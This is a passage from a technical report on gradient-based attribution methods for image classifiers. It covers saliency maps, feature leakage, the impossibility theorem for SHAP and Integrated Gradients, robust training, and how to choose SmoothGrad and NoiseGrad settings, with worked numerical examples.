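4. They subtract the accuracy for the bottom pixels from the accuracy for the top pixels.

A good ranking gives a positive difference, and a random one gives zero on average. A negative difference means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for the task than those with the largest.

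The researchers compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training alters each training image slightly, in whatever way most increases the network's error, and teaches the network to classify the altered image correctly.

| Images | Network | Difference, ordinary training | Difference, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | Two hidden layers | Positive | Positive and larger |
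| Clothes (FashionMNIST) | Two hidden layers | About the same as random for most k | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | Negative for k below 40% | Largely positive |
| ImageNet in ten broad classes | ResNet18 | Negative for k below 40% | Largely positive |

On the house numbers, adversarial training increased the difference by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points at k = 10%. Allowing larger alterations during training increased the difference on all four datasets.

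The negative results are striking, but they don't quite prove that the gradients misdescribe the original network. The retrained network may use pixels that the original ignored, as in Zhou and colleagues' example. In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) make the same objection to retraining in general. The masks could also reveal the correct class, because they depend on the gradient for the predicted class, so the pattern of black pixels may differ between classes. Shah and colleagues themselves say the test can't be conclusive when nobody knows which features the network learned.

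### BlockMNIST

They therefore built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they did know. Each image consists of two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, always contains a square with lines through it, which carries no information about the class. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

Both ordinary and adversarially trained networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly. Blacking out the null block left the predictions unchanged on almost every image, so the networks were using the digit. But the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

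Shah and colleagues suggest that the gradient for one image also highlights places where the digit appears in other images, which they call feature leakage. To test this, they trained ordinary networks on images with the digit always at the top. Detecting a digit at the bottom would not have helped these networks, and their gradients highlighted only the digit.

A simplified version of the data shows how leakage arises. Each input has ten numbers. One of the first five equals the label, which is 1 or −1, and the other nine numbers are zero. A network that adds up the first five numbers is always right. Its gradient is 1 for each of these five at every input, so it doesn't show which of them contained the label. As in the report's first linear example, the gradient correctly describes the effect of small changes but also gives nonzero attributions to features that are zero and contributed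 nothing.

A more flexible network could have a gradient that picks out the right number, but ordinary training doesn't necessarily produce one. Shah and colleagues consider a network with a single, infinitely wide hidden layer. According to earlier work they cite, if gradient descent on such a network converges, it reaches a maximum-margin classifier, one that separates the classes as widely as possible for weights of a given size. They prove that for data like this, with a little noise added, some maximum-margin classifier has equally large gradients at all the positions where the label can appear, and zero gradient elsewhere. The theorem doesn't show that training reaches this classifier rather than any others with the same margin, but trained networks with 10,000 hidden units did show the same pattern.

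Adversarial training removed the leakage on this data, and a short calculation suggests why. The researchers let each number change by up to 0.35. If the label is 1, lowering all five numbers by 0.35 reduces their sum from 1 to −0.75, so the network that adds them up gives the wrong answer. A network that ignores values between −0.35 and 0.35 still gives the right answer, because the number carrying the label only falls to 0.65 and the other four stay in the ignored range. The second network's gradient is zero wherever the input is zero, so it highlights only the number carrying the label.

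Multiplying the gradient by the input would also fix the attribution in the simplified data, because the four irrelevant numbers are zero. This wouldn't be enough in BlockMNIST, where the null block contains bright lines.

### Adding the same function to every class score

A classifier usually computes a score for each class, then uses softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. For two classes A and B, the probability of A is exp(s_A) / [exp(s_A) + exp(s_B)]. Adding the same number to both scores multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the probability doesn't change. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out that the added number can depend on the input. We can therefore give the scores almost any gradient without changing the predictions.

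Take a network with scores s_A = x₁ and s_B = −x₁, which ignores x₂. Now add 5x₂ to both scores.

| Quantity explained | Gradient before | Gradient after |
|---|---|---|
| Score of A | (1, 0) | (1, 5) |
| Score of A minus score of B | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Probability of A, at x₁ = 0 | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |

The gradient of A's score now gives x₂ five times as much weight as x₁, although x₂ has no effect on the probabilities. The gradients of the probability and of the difference between the scores do not have this problem. Neither does the gradient of the training loss, which depends on the scores only through the probabilities.

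Other methods have the same weakness when applied to a single class score. At the input (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and occlusion all give (1, 5) after the change. The score itself has changed a lot, so this doesn't contradict Lin and colleagues' guarantee.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on VGG19, an ImageNet network. After the network was deliberately altered, heat maps computed from the class scores consistently highlighted the upper left corner, while those computed from the probabilities did not change. Heat maps from class scores alone are therefore not enough to audit a network supplied by someone with a reason to hide its behaviour.

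It is less clear how much this matters for untampered networks. Training uses only the probabilities, so it doesn't directly limit what the scores have in common. But *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that gradient methods and others like Integrated Gradients located the relevant region better when explaining scores than when explaining probabilities. One likely reason is that a confident network's probability has a tiny gradient, only about (0.00009, 0) in the example above at x₁ = 5, so even slight noise can outweigh it. The difference between two scores avoids both problems, because whatever the scores share cancels out and the gradient at that point is still (2, 0).

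Srinivas and Fleuret also use a small, fast sine wave, like the one in the earlier two-feature example, to show that the loss gradient can be unreliable for another reason. Shah and colleagues report that their DiffROAR results hold for loss gradients too, so shifted scores can't fully explain those failures.

### Directions that real inputs never take

Training corrects a network's outputs on real inputs, but it has much less influence on how the output changes when an input moves in a direction in which real inputs never vary. In the copied-feature example, the data determine how the output changes when x₁ and x₂ rise together, but not when one rises and the other falls.

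This effect can be much larger in images. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, and most small changes to them add something like static instead of producing another realistic photograph. Suppose that 100 independent directions lead to realistic photographs, and that the output has a slope of 1 in each of them but only 0.1 in each of the other 150,428. The part of the gradient along the realistic directions then has length √100 = 10, and the part along the others has length 0.1 × √150,428 ≈ 39. About 94% of the gradient's squared length would come from changes that never occur in real photographs. The saliency map would look like noise even if the network classified every photograph correctly.

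These slopes are invented, but Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, measured something similar. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to estimate which directions are realistic around a CIFAR-10 image. They then changed the image by a fixed amount in random directions of each kind, and the outputs of ordinary ResNet18 networks changed more in the unrealistic directions.

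The researchers also prove that, for very small random changes, unrealistic directions account for the same share of the network's sensitivity as of the gradient's squared length. They add that the data don't define a right answer for an impossible image, because the best possible classifier compares how probable the image is under each class, and all these probabilities are zero.

In a later blog post, Srinivas, in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, describes the general difficulty as two models that agree on infinitely many inputs but have very different gradients. A reader replied that it would be better to speak of models that agree nearly everywhere of interest. This seems a more useful description, since the disagreement is in regions where few users care what the network does. (Someone defending a network against deliberate attacks does care, and for that purpose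 the noisy gradient contains real information.)

### The impossibility theorem

SHAP and Integrated Gradients compare the input with a baseline that may be far away, so they depend less on the model's behaviour very close to the input. But users often want to know about that behaviour, such as whether a slightly higher income would help a loan applicant or whether a prediction depends on a watermark. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for such questions, scores from these methods can be no better than random guessing.

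The theorem applies to any method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. As before, a method is complete if its scores add up to the change in the model's output, here measured from the average output over the baseline. Linear has a narrower meaning here. It requires that when a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

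The theorem also needs two assumptions.

- The feature can take a continuous range of values around its present one, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about. A black image or a sample of training data will usually do.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this if the behaviour near the input is itself piecewise linear.

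A model with a single feature shows how the proof works. Let the output f(x) equal x whenever x is between 0.9 and 1.1. For the input x = 1 and a baseline of 0, completeness requires the feature's score to be f(1) − f(0), which is 1 − f(0). We can choose any value for f(0) and join it to the fixed part with a straight line. Setting f(0) to 0, 1 or 3 gives a score of 1, 0 or −2, respectively. In all three models, raising x slightly from 1 raises the output by the same amount.

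Conversely, we can build models that have the same score but behave in opposite ways near the input. By linearity, the argument extends to models with many features.

Bilodeau and colleagues express the result as a statistical test. A user looks at the score to decide between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "it falls". Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of accepting the second when it is true, each for the model on which the test does worst. Under the theorem, the two add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. So a positive score doesn't imply that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the output is insensitive to it. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near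 zero as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

Defenders of SHAP could reply that it was never meant to answer these local questions. In the one-feature example, the score of 0 is correct because the output is the same at 1 as at 0, so the calculation is not at fault. But the many people who use the scores to answer local questions still get wrong answers.

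The theorem is also about the worst case, and ordinary training might rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues address this partly by studying a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. They prove that, with a suitable baseline, the sign of the attribution score disagrees with the slope at x = 1 between 25% and 50% of the time.

They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and checked whether its attribution score predicted the network's response. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was close to chance on images. The image result is less informative because each feature was a single pixel, and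 changing one pixel usually has very little effect.

All the tested methods still describe linear models correctly. The plain gradient failed to show which block a BlockMNIST network relied on, but it reliably shows whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change. Complete and linear methods may do no better than guessing on that task.

For larger changes, users can query the network directly. If its output can't change too quickly, any substantial response must extend over a range of nearby inputs, and enough random queries will find it. In one of the researchers' examples, ten pixels of a watermark may each change by 5%. About 20,000 queries are enough to detect whether this can change the output by more than 1%, with over 90% probability and no false alarms. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, so the method works for testing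 a few suspect features but not a whole image.

### Training for smoothness or robustness

Adversarial training improved the gradients in both of Shah and colleagues' experiments. Another approach, gradient-norm regularisation, adds the squared length of the gradient to the training loss as a penalty. This squared length is the sum of a realistic part and an unrealistic part. The network can reduce the unrealistic part without changing its answers on real images, but reducing the realistic part makes the classes harder to tell apart, so the unrealistic part should shrink first.

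Srinivas and colleagues found this pattern on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of robust training. As they strengthened the training, they saw three stages.

- With weak robustness, the networks were accurate but still too sensitive to unrealistic changes, and their gradients looked noisy.
- With moderate robustness, this sensitivity fell below the sensitivity to realistic changes, which had stayed about the same. The gradients looked most like the images' own structure at this stage.
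- With excessive robustness, the networks also stopped responding to realistic changes. Accuracy fell steeply and the gradients got worse again.

The researchers judged the gradients by comparing them with the output of a diffusion model, an image generator that estimates how to make an image more typical of the data. This comparison shows whether a gradient resembles the data, not whether it identifies the features the network uses. A smaller experiment tested feature use more directly by adding an irrelevant letter A to images of digits. An adversarially trained network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter, relative to noise on the digit, than an ordinary network was.

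*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) offers a geometric explanation. A classifier's answer changes at a decision boundary, and the direction straight across the nearest boundary shows which features would change the answer soonest. In a robust network, the gradient at the input is closer to this direction. On ImageNet, the average distance between the gradient at the input and the gradient at the nearest boundary was 8.48 for an ordinary network and 0.41 for one of the robust networks. Some of this drop may reflect smaller gradients in the robust network.

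The loss of accuracy varies. In Srinivas and Fleuret's experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, gradient-norm regularisation reduced accuracy from 78.0% to 76.6%. Nielsen and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on noisy CIFAR-10 images, and it reached 70% accuracy instead of 84%. The same kind of training did not reduce accuracy on three medical datasets.

### Whether the explanation transfers

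A more serious objection is that robust training produces a different network, whose attributions may be correct without describing the original. Wang and colleagues mention that robust networks don't use features whose meaning can change with imperceptible changes to the image, which is one reason to expect a difference. If an ordinary network recognises cats by their ears and a faint texture in the fur, a robust one may use only the ears. Its cleaner map would then omit the texture, and an auditor might never learn that the original relies on it.

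Srinivas and Fleuret report contrary evidence. They replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients by the image's mean value, then measured the ordinary network's accuracy on the altered images. The ordinary network kept more of its accuracy when they chose the pixels using a smoother network's gradients instead of its own, so the smoother network's gradients were better at identifying pixels the ordinary network didn't need. This suggests that the two networks share many important features, but it is weak evidence about any particular feature, because a map that only separated the object from the background would probably pass the same test.

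Nielsen and colleagues conclude that robust networks produce more plausible attribution maps but are not, in general, more explainable. Their test adds a scaled-down copy of the map to the image and gives a better score when accuracy falls further. But robust training aims to make networks hard to disturb, so a robust network could score badly even if its map were correct.

The objection no longer applies if the robust network replaces the original in use, because the explanation then describes the network that makes the decisions. A scientist who only wants to learn about the data can also switch to the robust network. But an auditor of an existing network needs a method that works on the original.

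Wang and colleagues propose a method that applies Integrated Gradients with the nearest input that gets a different answer as the baseline. Finding the exact nearest input takes too much computation, so they use adversarial attacks to find a close one. On ordinary networks, this method matched human-drawn boxes around objects better than earlier methods did, though such a match measures only how plausible the scores look to people. Because the baseline is so close to the input, the first assumption of the impossibility theorem may not hold. The theorem then would not apply to this method, but that wouldn't show that the scores answer local questions correctly.

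SmoothGrad is a simpler option that requires no retraining. Wang and colleagues note that its result is exactly the gradient of a smoothed version of the network, whose output is the original network's average output over noisy copies of the input. The smoothed version is again not quite the network in use, and the two can differ more as the noise increases.

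## Choosing the amount of smoothing and other settings

Anyone who uses SmoothGrad has to decide how much to smooth. Too little smoothing lets the small, fast errors left over from training dominate the attribution, while too much averages away the signal along with the errors. There is often a good setting in between, but for an ordinary network there is no known right answer to test it against.

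### A worked example

Suppose the true function is sin(x) and the network has learned sin(x) + 0.01 sin(100x). As in the earlier two-feature example, no output is wrong by more than 0.01. At x = 0, the true gradient is cos 0 = 1, but the learned gradient is cos 0 + cos 0 = 2, which is twice as large.

If SmoothGrad's noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s (its width), the average of cos(ωx) around x = 0 is exp(−ω²s²/2). The smoothed gradient is therefore

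exp(−s²/2) + exp(−5000s²).

The first term is what remains of the signal, and the second is what remains of the ripple.

| Width s | Signal | Ripple | Smoothed gradient | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.607 | 1.606 | 61% |
| 0.02 | 1.000 | 0.135 | 1.135 | 14% |
| 0.04 | 0.999 | 0.0003 | 0.9995 | 0.05% |
| 0.2 | 0.980 | 0 | 0.980 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.882 | 0 | 0.882 | 12% |
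| 1 | 0.607 | 0 | 0.607 | 39% |

Any width between about 0.025 and 0.32 keeps the error below 5%. The range is this wide because the ripple is 100 times faster than the signal, so as the width increases, the ripple disappears long before the signal starts to fade. If the network had learned sin(x) − 0.2 sin(5x) instead, its gradient at x = 0 would be 0, and no width would bring the average within 16% of the right answer.

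The formula assumes infinitely many noisy copies, and using a finite number adds a sampling error. At a width of 0.04, the ripple's gradient varies between −1 and 1 from copy to copy, with a standard deviation of about 0.71. The average of 50 copies is typically off by 0.71/√50, or about 0.1, which is 200 times the error in the table. Reducing this sampling error to 0.01 would take 5,000 copies. With only 50, all widths from about 0.03 to 0.2 do about equally well, because the sampling error is larger than the other errors.

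Smoothing also guarantees a limit on the gradient's error, which the plain gradient lacks. The smoothed gradient equals the average of f(x + sZ)·Z/s, where Z is a standard normal random number, so it depends only on outputs. If no output is off by more than ε, the smoothed gradients of the learned and true functions differ by at most about 0.8ε/s. In the example, this limit is 0.2 at a width of 0.04 and 0.08 at a width of 0.1. As with the removal-based methods, the outputs must also be accurate on the altered inputs, which accuracy on real inputs doesn't establish.

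### The SmoothGrad algorithm

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, introduced the method for images.

1. They choose a noise level, as a fraction of the difference between the largest and smallest pixel values, and a number of copies n.
2. They make n copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise to every pixel.
3. They compute the gradient of the class score for each copy.
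4. They average the n gradients.

The researchers recommend a noise level of 10% to 20%, and found that using more than 50 copies changed the maps little. They judged the maps by eye and noted that the best noise level depends on the image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the recommended levels correspond to widths of 0.1 to 0.2, which would work well in the sine example. But the signal and the ripples in a real network may not be as far apart as in that example.

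Smilkov and colleagues did find evidence of such ripples. They followed the derivative for a single pixel along a short line between two images that look identical to a person. The derivative changed sharply, even though the network classified every image on the line correctly. They concluded that an average of the gradient over nearby points would be more meaningful than the gradient at any one point, but acknowledged that the scattered pixels in a raw gradient map might be important to the network.

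Noise at the recommended level can also push pixels outside their valid range. A black pixel falls below the minimum value in half of the noisy copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that almost every SmoothGrad map contains noise from such out-of-range values, with a share as high as 12.6%. A smoother-looking map isn't necessarily more accurate. Shah and colleagues note that well-known methods meant to reduce visual noise have done worse than plain gradients on several sanity checks.

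### Why different widths can give contradictory maps

Taking the gradient multiplies the height of a wave by its frequency ω, and averaging multiplies it by exp(−ω²s²/2). The combined effect is strongest at ω = 1/s, so the width s determines which frequency a SmoothGrad map is most sensitive to. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, describe this combination as a band-pass filter, which lets through only a limited range of frequencies.

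A network that computes sin(x₁) + 0.02 sin(100x₂) has a gradient of (1, 2) at (0, 0), so x₂ ranks first. Smoothing with a width of 0.04 changes the gradient to about (1, 0.0007), so x₁ ranks first. Both rankings describe the network correctly, the first for tiny changes to the inputs and the second for larger ones.

To avoid choosing the smoothing width arbitrarily, Mehrpanah and colleagues propose either picking the width whose filter best matches the network's own frequencies or averaging the maps over many widths. Neither method needs ground truth. However, they define the best width as the one that extracts the most information about the network, whether or not a person would find that information relevant. A ripple left over from training is also information about the network, so this criterion could favour a width that preserves it.

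Both proposals average squared gradients, which can't cancel each other. In the sine example, the average squared gradient at a width of 0.04 is about 1.5 instead of 1, and widening the noise to 0.2 hardly changes it. This contradicts the researchers' formula for squared gradients, which implies that noise suppresses fast waves here too. Squaring still helped in their ImageNet tests, improving the deletion score from 0.179 to 0.157 (lower is better). With the supposedly optimal width, the score was 0.187.

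*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) measures how far smoothing takes an explanation from the original network. It estimates this "explanation gap" as the difference in average spatial frequency between a method's maps and the plain gradient. For a small ReLU network trained on Imagenette, the gap was 0.104 for SmoothGrad, 0.097 for Grad-CAM and 0.007 for Integrated Gradients. Training the network with a rounded version of ReLU reduced SmoothGrad's gap to 0.005, because the new network's plain gradient was already smoother than the ReLU network's SmoothGrad map.

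The measure misses some differences between maps, because a map and its mirror image have the same frequencies. A large gap should worry an auditor more than a scientist, because the removed ripples may be noise in the model.

### NoiseGrad and FusionGrad

*NoiseGrad* (Bykov, Hedström and colleagues, 2021) adds noise to the weights instead of the input. It multiplies every weight by its own random number, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, and computes the attribution for the altered network. It repeats this for M altered networks and averages the attributions. Since it leaves the input unchanged, it can't create out-of-range pixels.

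The researchers don't think smoothing fully explains why such averaging helps. They found that SmoothGrad's recommended noise moves many images across a decision boundary, which lowers accuracy considerably. They hypothesize that gradients are strongest and most informative near the boundary. SmoothGrad moves the image towards the boundary, while NoiseGrad moves the boundary towards the image.

Weight noise and input noise can have quite different effects. Suppose the network in the sine example has four weights, 1 and 1 for the signal and 0.01 and 100 for the ripple. At x = 0 the ripple's gradient is the product of its two weights. Multiplying each by an independent random number with mean 1 leaves the average product at 1, so NoiseGrad returns the wrong answer of 2 at any noise level. At x = 1 the same weight noise shifts the ripple sideways. With σ = 0.04, the average falls from 1.40 to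 0.54, which is the correct value. In this network, noise on a weight that multiplies the input acts like noise on the input in proportion to its size, so an input of zero receives none. (A deep network has biases and many layers, so the effect there is less clear-cut.)

FusionGrad runs each of NoiseGrad's altered networks on each of SmoothGrad's noisy images and averages the attributions, so 10 networks and 10 images give 100 attributions. NoiseGrad alone needs 25 to 50 altered networks, according to the researchers. Altering millions of weights takes time. With 100 samples on a ResNet18, NoiseGrad was about 7.5 times slower than SmoothGrad for plain gradients and twice as slow for Integrated Gradients. NoiseGrad still takes much less computation than training an ensemble.

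To measure the gains, Bykov and colleagues pasted handwritten digits onto random CIFAR-10 photographs. The backgrounds had no relation to the digits, so the researchers assumed the network used only the digits. To measure localisation, they took as many top-ranked pixels as there are in a square around the digit and calculated the share that fell inside the square. The square covers a quarter of the image, so a random ranking would score 0.25. Faithfulness is the correlation between the scores of a group of pixels and the change in output when those pixels turn black. Sensitivity is the largest change in the map when the input changes slightly.

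| Method, applied to plain gradients | Localisation (higher is better) | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.076 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.059 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.022 |
| FusionGrad | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.015 |

Smoothing of any kind produced most of the gain in localisation, and NoiseGrad added little to what SmoothGrad achieved. The clearest advantage of NoiseGrad and FusionGrad is that their maps are less sensitive to the input, but an insensitive map can still be wrong.

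Smoothing also made some attributions worse. For Gradient SHAP, an approximation of SHAP based on gradients, SmoothGrad reduced localisation from 0.45 to 0.42 on the digits and from 0.58 to 0.48 on ImageNet. NoiseGrad raised it slightly, to 0.47 and 0.59. Gradient SHAP already averages over noisy inputs, so SmoothGrad may have brought the total input noise above the best level. The ImageNet scores are less reliable because those networks may legitimately use the background.

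### The 5% accuracy-drop rule

A noise level of σ = 0.2 can be harmless in one network and destructive in another, so a fixed σ can't serve as a general recommendation. Bykov and colleagues recommend raising σ until the network has lost about 5% of its accuracy above chance. The relative drop is

1 − [accuracy(σ) − chance] / [accuracy(0) − chance].

Suppose a network distinguishes ten digits with 98.5% accuracy, which is 88.5 percentage points above the 10% expected by chance. Five percent of 88.5 is about 4.4, so the user increases the noise until average accuracy falls by 4.4 points, to about 94%.

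For FusionGrad, the main text recommends halving the noise levels given by the separate rules for SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad. The appendix instead sets the input noise to 10% and adjusts the weight noise until the combined accuracy drop is about 5%. These two methods can give different noise levels, so anyone who reports FusionGrad results should state which one they used.

The rule is useful because measuring accuracy requires labels but not the right attributions. The evidence for the rule, however, comes from a task where the right attributions are known. The researchers increased the weight noise in networks of several architectures trained on the pasted digits, and compared the maps with the known position of the digit. In general, the maps improved until the relative accuracy drop reached about 5%, then got worse. The rule applies this result to tasks where the right attributions are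 unknown.

The hypothesis about decision boundaries gives some reason to expect a similar pattern elsewhere, since a small drop in accuracy shows that some boundaries have moved past some images. But it doesn't imply that the best drop is 5% rather than 1% or 15%. The rule worked for both small and large architectures on the pasted digits, which is good evidence that it adjusts to the network but much weaker evidence that it adjusts to the task. All the digits were 16 pixels wide in images 32 pixels wide, and a task that depends on one thin line might tolerate less smoothing.

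Accuracy also measures only whether the answer changes. Noise could reorder the features a network uses without changing any answer, as the copied-feature example shows. A 5% drop in accuracy is best treated as a way to put noise levels on a common scale and a reasonable place to start a search.

### How much the settings matter

In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) varied the settings of several attribution methods on 1,735 ImageNet photographs. They used standard GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 networks and an adversarially trained version of each. All four networks classified every photograph correctly.

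SmoothGrad maps of the standard networks changed when the number of copies rose from 50 to as many as 800. For one extreme photograph, the average structural similarity to the 50-copy map was only 0.36 for the standard ResNet, compared with 0.92 for the robust one. Part of this difference comes from the sampling error in the sine example, which is larger when gradients vary more between copies. The maps also depended on the noise level, more strongly for the standard networks than for the robust ones.

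Occlusion maps depend on the size of the patch. Patches of up to 29 pixels gave blank maps for a tennis ball 84 pixels wide, because the network still recognised the ball when it was partly covered. For a ball 19 pixels wide, the highlighted region grew with the patch and became larger than the ball. Someone who doesn't know the size of the relevant feature can't choose the right patch size in advance.

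Averaging over a whole dataset hid much of this variation. Changing a setting altered a standard network's localisation score for a single photograph by about half its average value (one standard deviation). But the score rose for some photographs and fell for others, so the dataset average could stay nearly constant. A setting that works well on average may therefore be wrong for the particular input a user needs explained.

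Bansal and colleagues found that smoothing can make the explanations of different networks look alike. As the number of noisy copies increased, the SmoothGrad maps of a standard network came to resemble the plain gradient of its robust counterpart, with structural similarity rising by a factor of up to about 1.4. Guided backpropagation also raised the average similarity, from 0.24 to 0.38. They warn that such denoising could mislead people about which network they are looking at.

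A more innocent explanation for some of the increase is that smoothing uncovers similarity that was already there. Suppose the slow parts of the two networks' gradients have a correlation of 0.5, and unrelated ripples make up half the variance of the standard network's map. The ripples reduce the correlation between the maps to 0.5 × √0.5, or 0.35. Removing them restores it to 0.5, which is also an increase by a factor of 1.4. The warning to auditors still applies, because the ripples are a real difference between the networks and one reason a standard network is easier to fool than a robust one. Anyone who compares networks by their smoothed maps should also compare the unsmoothed ones.

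### The baseline and steps of Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients depends on a baseline and on the number of steps used to approximate the average gradient along the path. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) relates the choice of baseline to what it means for a feature to be missing, and notes that each choice makes its own assumptions. In AttributionLab, whether Integrated Gradients passed the test depended on the baseline.

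The baseline also determines how much model noise the path averages out. In the earlier two-feature example, Integrated Gradients gave (2, 0) at the input (1, 1) because the path from (0, 0) ran along a wave. If we move the baseline to (0, 0.1), the path crosses the waves and the attribution is about (0.95, 0.95), compared with a correct answer of (1, 0.9). When no single baseline is clearly right, averaging over several reduces the effect of an unlucky path, but the scores then compare the input with a mixture of baselines.

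Too few steps introduce a separate error. For the learned function sin(x) + 0.01 sin(100x), with input 1 and baseline 0, the exact score is the change in output, 0.836. With 16 equally spaced steps the result is 1.78, because the steps are almost exactly one period of the sin(100x) term apart and nearly all land where that term is steepest. With 50 steps the result is 0.832, and with 100 steps 0.834.

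Completeness makes this error easy to detect, because a user can double the number of steps until the scores add up to the right total and stop changing. But this check only shows that the calculation is accurate for the given network. In the two-feature example, the attribution (2, 0) has exactly the right total with any number of steps.

### The sample count of LIME

In Bansal and colleagues' tests, LIME's maps differed between random seeds and between runs with 500 and 1,000 masked images. Each score is a fitted coefficient, so it has estimation error. If every segment is masked half the time and all masked images are weighted equally, that error is about 2r/√N, where N is the number of masked images and r is the typical difference between the network's output and the linear model's prediction.

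Suppose r is 0.1 and we divide a photograph into 50 segments whose scores add up to 1, so the average score is 0.02. The error in each score is then about 0.009 with 500 masked images and 0.006 with 1,000. Both errors are too large for us to rank segments of average importance reliably. With 10,000 masked images, the error is 0.002.

LIME's average accuracy depended far more on the number of segments than on the seed. On the insertion test, changing the number of segments produced a standard deviation about 130 times as large as changing the seed did. Taking more samples can almost eliminate the differences between seeds, but it doesn't show how to divide the image, and the result can still depend mainly on that choice.

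### A selection procedure

When the real task has no ground truth, the best option is to tune the settings on a similar task that does. The following procedure combines the planted-feature designs with the lessons about random seeds.

1. Build a tuning task from the same kind of data as the real one, using the same architecture and training. Plant features that resemble the real ones in size and contrast, and check that the network's accuracy depends on them, as Zhou and colleagues did by reassigning labels.
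2. Train several networks with different seeds, and set some of them aside.
3. On the remaining networks, try settings that differ by a constant factor, such as noise levels of 2.5%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. For NoiseGrad, record the accuracy drop at each setting, because the drop is easier to transfer to another network than σ is. Use enough samples that repeated runs agree.
4. Keep every setting whose score is close to the best, including no smoothing if it qualifies.
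5. Test these settings on the networks set aside, with new images. Also run them on networks that don't use the planted feature, to check that the method doesn't highlight it regardless.
6. Explain the real network at both ends of the surviving range and in the middle. Report the range, and treat any feature whose rank changes within it as uncertain.

Step 5 uses new seeds to guard against choosing a setting that only scored well by luck. If 20 settings are equally good and each measured score has a random error of 0.02, the highest-scoring one will appear about 0.04 better than average.

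Reporting a range also helps when the real network differs from the tuning networks. Suppose that tuning on the sine example gives acceptable widths from 0.025 to 0.32, with the best result at 0.04, but the real network's error varies more slowly, as 0.05 sin(20x), which again doubles the gradient at x = 0. A width of 0.04 would leave an error of 73%, while a width of 0.2 would reduce it to 2%. The user still wouldn't know which width is right, but large differences between maps made with widths across the range would show that the choice matters, which a single map made with the best setting would not.

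The procedure can fail if the planted features are a poor substitute for the real ones. A large watermark survives heavy smoothing, so tuning on it could favour settings that erase a hairline fracture in an X-ray. In the sine example, we could call the fast wave noise only because we had chosen the true function. If the true function were sin(x) + 0.01 sin(100x), the plain gradient would be right and any smoothing would make it wrong. Planting fine details as well as coarse ones in the tuning task would reveal part of this problem. However, networks trained on that task may learn planted features more strongly than real ones, as Casper and colleagues warned about triggers.

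No amount of smoothing corrects a network that relies on the wrong feature. The copied-feature network with weights (0.1, 0.9) has the same gradient at every input, so SmoothGrad returns (0.1, 0.9) at any noise width. NoiseGrad returns the same values on average, because its random factors have a mean of 1. A wide range of settings would therefore seem acceptable, even though all of them give nine tenths of the credit to the wrong feature.
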